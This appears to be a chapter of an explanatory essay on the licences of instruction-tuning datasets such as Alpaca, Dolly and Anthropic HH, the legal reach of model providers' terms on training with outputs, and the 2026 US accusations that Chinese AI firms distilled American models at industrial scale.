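Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca: LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms, and the lack of adequate safety measures. Replacing the base model dealt with only the first. When Nomic AI switched from LLaMA to GPT-J, it gained a base model that businesses could use, but the answers in its training data still came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the question of OpenAI's terms remained.

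A non-commercial licence and a ban on competing models also restrict different things. A dental chain that used Alpaca to draft appointment letters would be using it commercially without competing with OpenAI. A university that gave away a rival to ChatGPT might be competing with OpenAI even though its use was non-commercial.

Anthropic HH is the simplest case because Anthropic published its own models' replies under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

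### How StableLM became non-commercial

The page for Stability AI's smaller base model, *stablelm-base-alpha-3b*, lists a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use if users give credit and share any adaptations on the same terms. For the tuned models, Stability AI instead used the non-commercial CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence, "in-line with the original non-commercial license specified by Stanford Alpaca".

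Alpaca therefore determined the licence of the whole model, although it supplied only about 8% of the examples outside ShareGPT. Leaving it out would have removed the reason Stability AI gave for the licence, but not the problem with OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI's models also generated the answers in GPT4All and most of those in ShareGPT.

### What Dolly's licence still requires

Databricks avoided all three restrictions by tuning Pythia, which has a permissive licence, on answers its own employees had written. Anyone who redistributes the dataset must still credit Databricks, and anyone who publishes an adapted version, such as a translation, must use the same licence or a compatible one. Databricks had little choice about this second condition, because contributors had copied passages from Wikipedia, whose text also has a share-alike licence.

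It is less clear whether a model trained on the Dolly dataset counts as an adaptation of it. Databricks released the weights of Dolly 2.0 under the MIT licence, which has no share-alike condition, so it evidently thought not. MosaicML was more cautious and launched MPT-7B-Instruct, tuned on Dolly and HH, under the Dolly dataset's licence.

StableLM-Tuned-Alpha was trained on both Dolly and Alpaca. If a tuned model is an adaptation of its training data, Dolly's licence would require the model's terms to allow commercial use, while Alpaca's would forbid it. No licence could satisfy both, so nobody could legally release a model trained on both datasets. Stability AI's choice of licence is therefore permissible only if Dolly's share-alike condition doesn't extend to the weights.

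### Who has to follow a teacher's terms

OpenAI still restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. One exception in OpenAI's 2023 business terms let customers use outputs to build classifiers, provided they didn't distribute the classifiers.

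These terms clearly apply to a customer who generates answers and trains a competing model on them. It is less clear that they apply to a startup that has no OpenAI account and downloads a published dataset of ChatGPT's answers, because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. OpenAI might still have a claim against the person who generated the answers.

Copyright can bind people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, but it doesn't fit machine-written answers well. US copyright law requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights it has in an output to the customer. A dataset's publisher can try to pass on a restriction through its licence, as Stanford did with Alpaca. But if nobody owns the copyright in the answers, a licence for them may be hard to enforce too.

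The startup's position is weaker if it also has an OpenAI account, because it has then accepted OpenAI's terms. A court would still have to decide whether those terms cover answers that OpenAI's model generated for someone else, and cautious companies avoid using such data.

### Missing and wrong licences

Developers often cannot rely on hosting sites to find out a dataset's licence. A 2023 audit by Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. By searching papers and original repositories, the auditors reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%.

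Repackaging can easily introduce such errors. Someone might correct typos in Alpaca, merge it with two other datasets and upload the result with an MIT label. The label doesn't change Stanford's licence, but a developer who finds only the merged version has no reason to suspect a restriction. The error is then likely to spread to every model and dataset built on that copy.

In a December 2024 follow-up, the same initiative examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in the widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's licence can therefore be looser than the terms on its contents, even when the licence is reported correctly.

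### The accusations of 2026

In 2023, the arguments were mostly about what small teams could do with published datasets. By 2026, American companies and the US government were accusing large Chinese developers of collecting model outputs on a far greater scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 300 times as many exchanges as Alpaca has records. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

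On 8 September US security agencies published a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used intermediaries to hide their identity. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make those replies less useful as training data.

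Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so a later version could have used GPT-5, but not within the period given. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what, though they don't show that the central accusation is false.

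The Chinese government rejected the accusations without addressing these details. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Two days after the advisory, none of the companies was publicly known to have answered the specific allegations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

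In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, says the accusations have no legal basis, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts on them. The spokesperson also accuses the US of double standards, saying American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry had made the same claim about American companies in July, as reported in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

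Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate. They object to companies breaking the terms of use and disguising who they are, which the charge of double standards leaves out. Many Chinese models have licences that let anyone train on their outputs, so an American company that does so usually breaks no agreement.

The ministry has a stronger case on the law. Reuters notes in the AsiaOne story that distillation isn't illegal. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue for breach of contract, but the breach itself is not a crime. Setting up fraudulent accounts might violate other laws, whatever the account holder does with the answers. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

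### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which leave little doubt that the practice is common. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for tuning a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller Qwen models. Government documents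 encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

The alleged volume of distillation is enough to have shaped how the Chinese models reason and reply, but their base models would still have required a great deal of independent work. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of that, too few to replace pretraining. But ten billion tokens is about the size of OpenThoughts 3, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary Qwen models into good reasoners.

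The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, describes this as a direct challenge to the figure that led markets to believe a leading model could be cheap. But DeepSeek had stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. People who took it as the full cost of V3 were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

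The dispute over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how hard distillation claims are to check from outside. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

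Xia's timeline is good evidence that Moonshot AI did not build K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a last round of tuning on them, which can take days or even hours.

李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to new architecture. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for undermining the business of leading labs, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), but the agencies still repeated it in September.

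### Teachers with permissive licences

People who make open datasets can now avoid most of these problems by choosing a teacher model whose licence allows training on its outputs. This was hardly possible in early 2023, when the strongest chat models belonged to companies that restricted such use. The licence for Meta's Llama 2, released that July, also barred using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, provided that the resulting models' names begin with "Llama".

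In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and stated explicitly that others could distil it. Alibaba released QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. R1 and QwQ-32B are the two main teachers behind Olmo 3's reasoning data. A developer can now get far better answers than Alpaca's without accepting OpenAI's terms or asking thousands of employees to write the answers.

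But DeepSeek and Alibaba are both on the US agencies' list. If the accusations are right, some of the text in today's permissively licensed datasets comes indirectly from American models whose terms forbade this use. DeepSeek can't waive another company's terms through its own licence. However, a developer who only downloaded R1's answers never agreed to those terms, and is in much the same position as the startup that downloads ChatGPT's answers.
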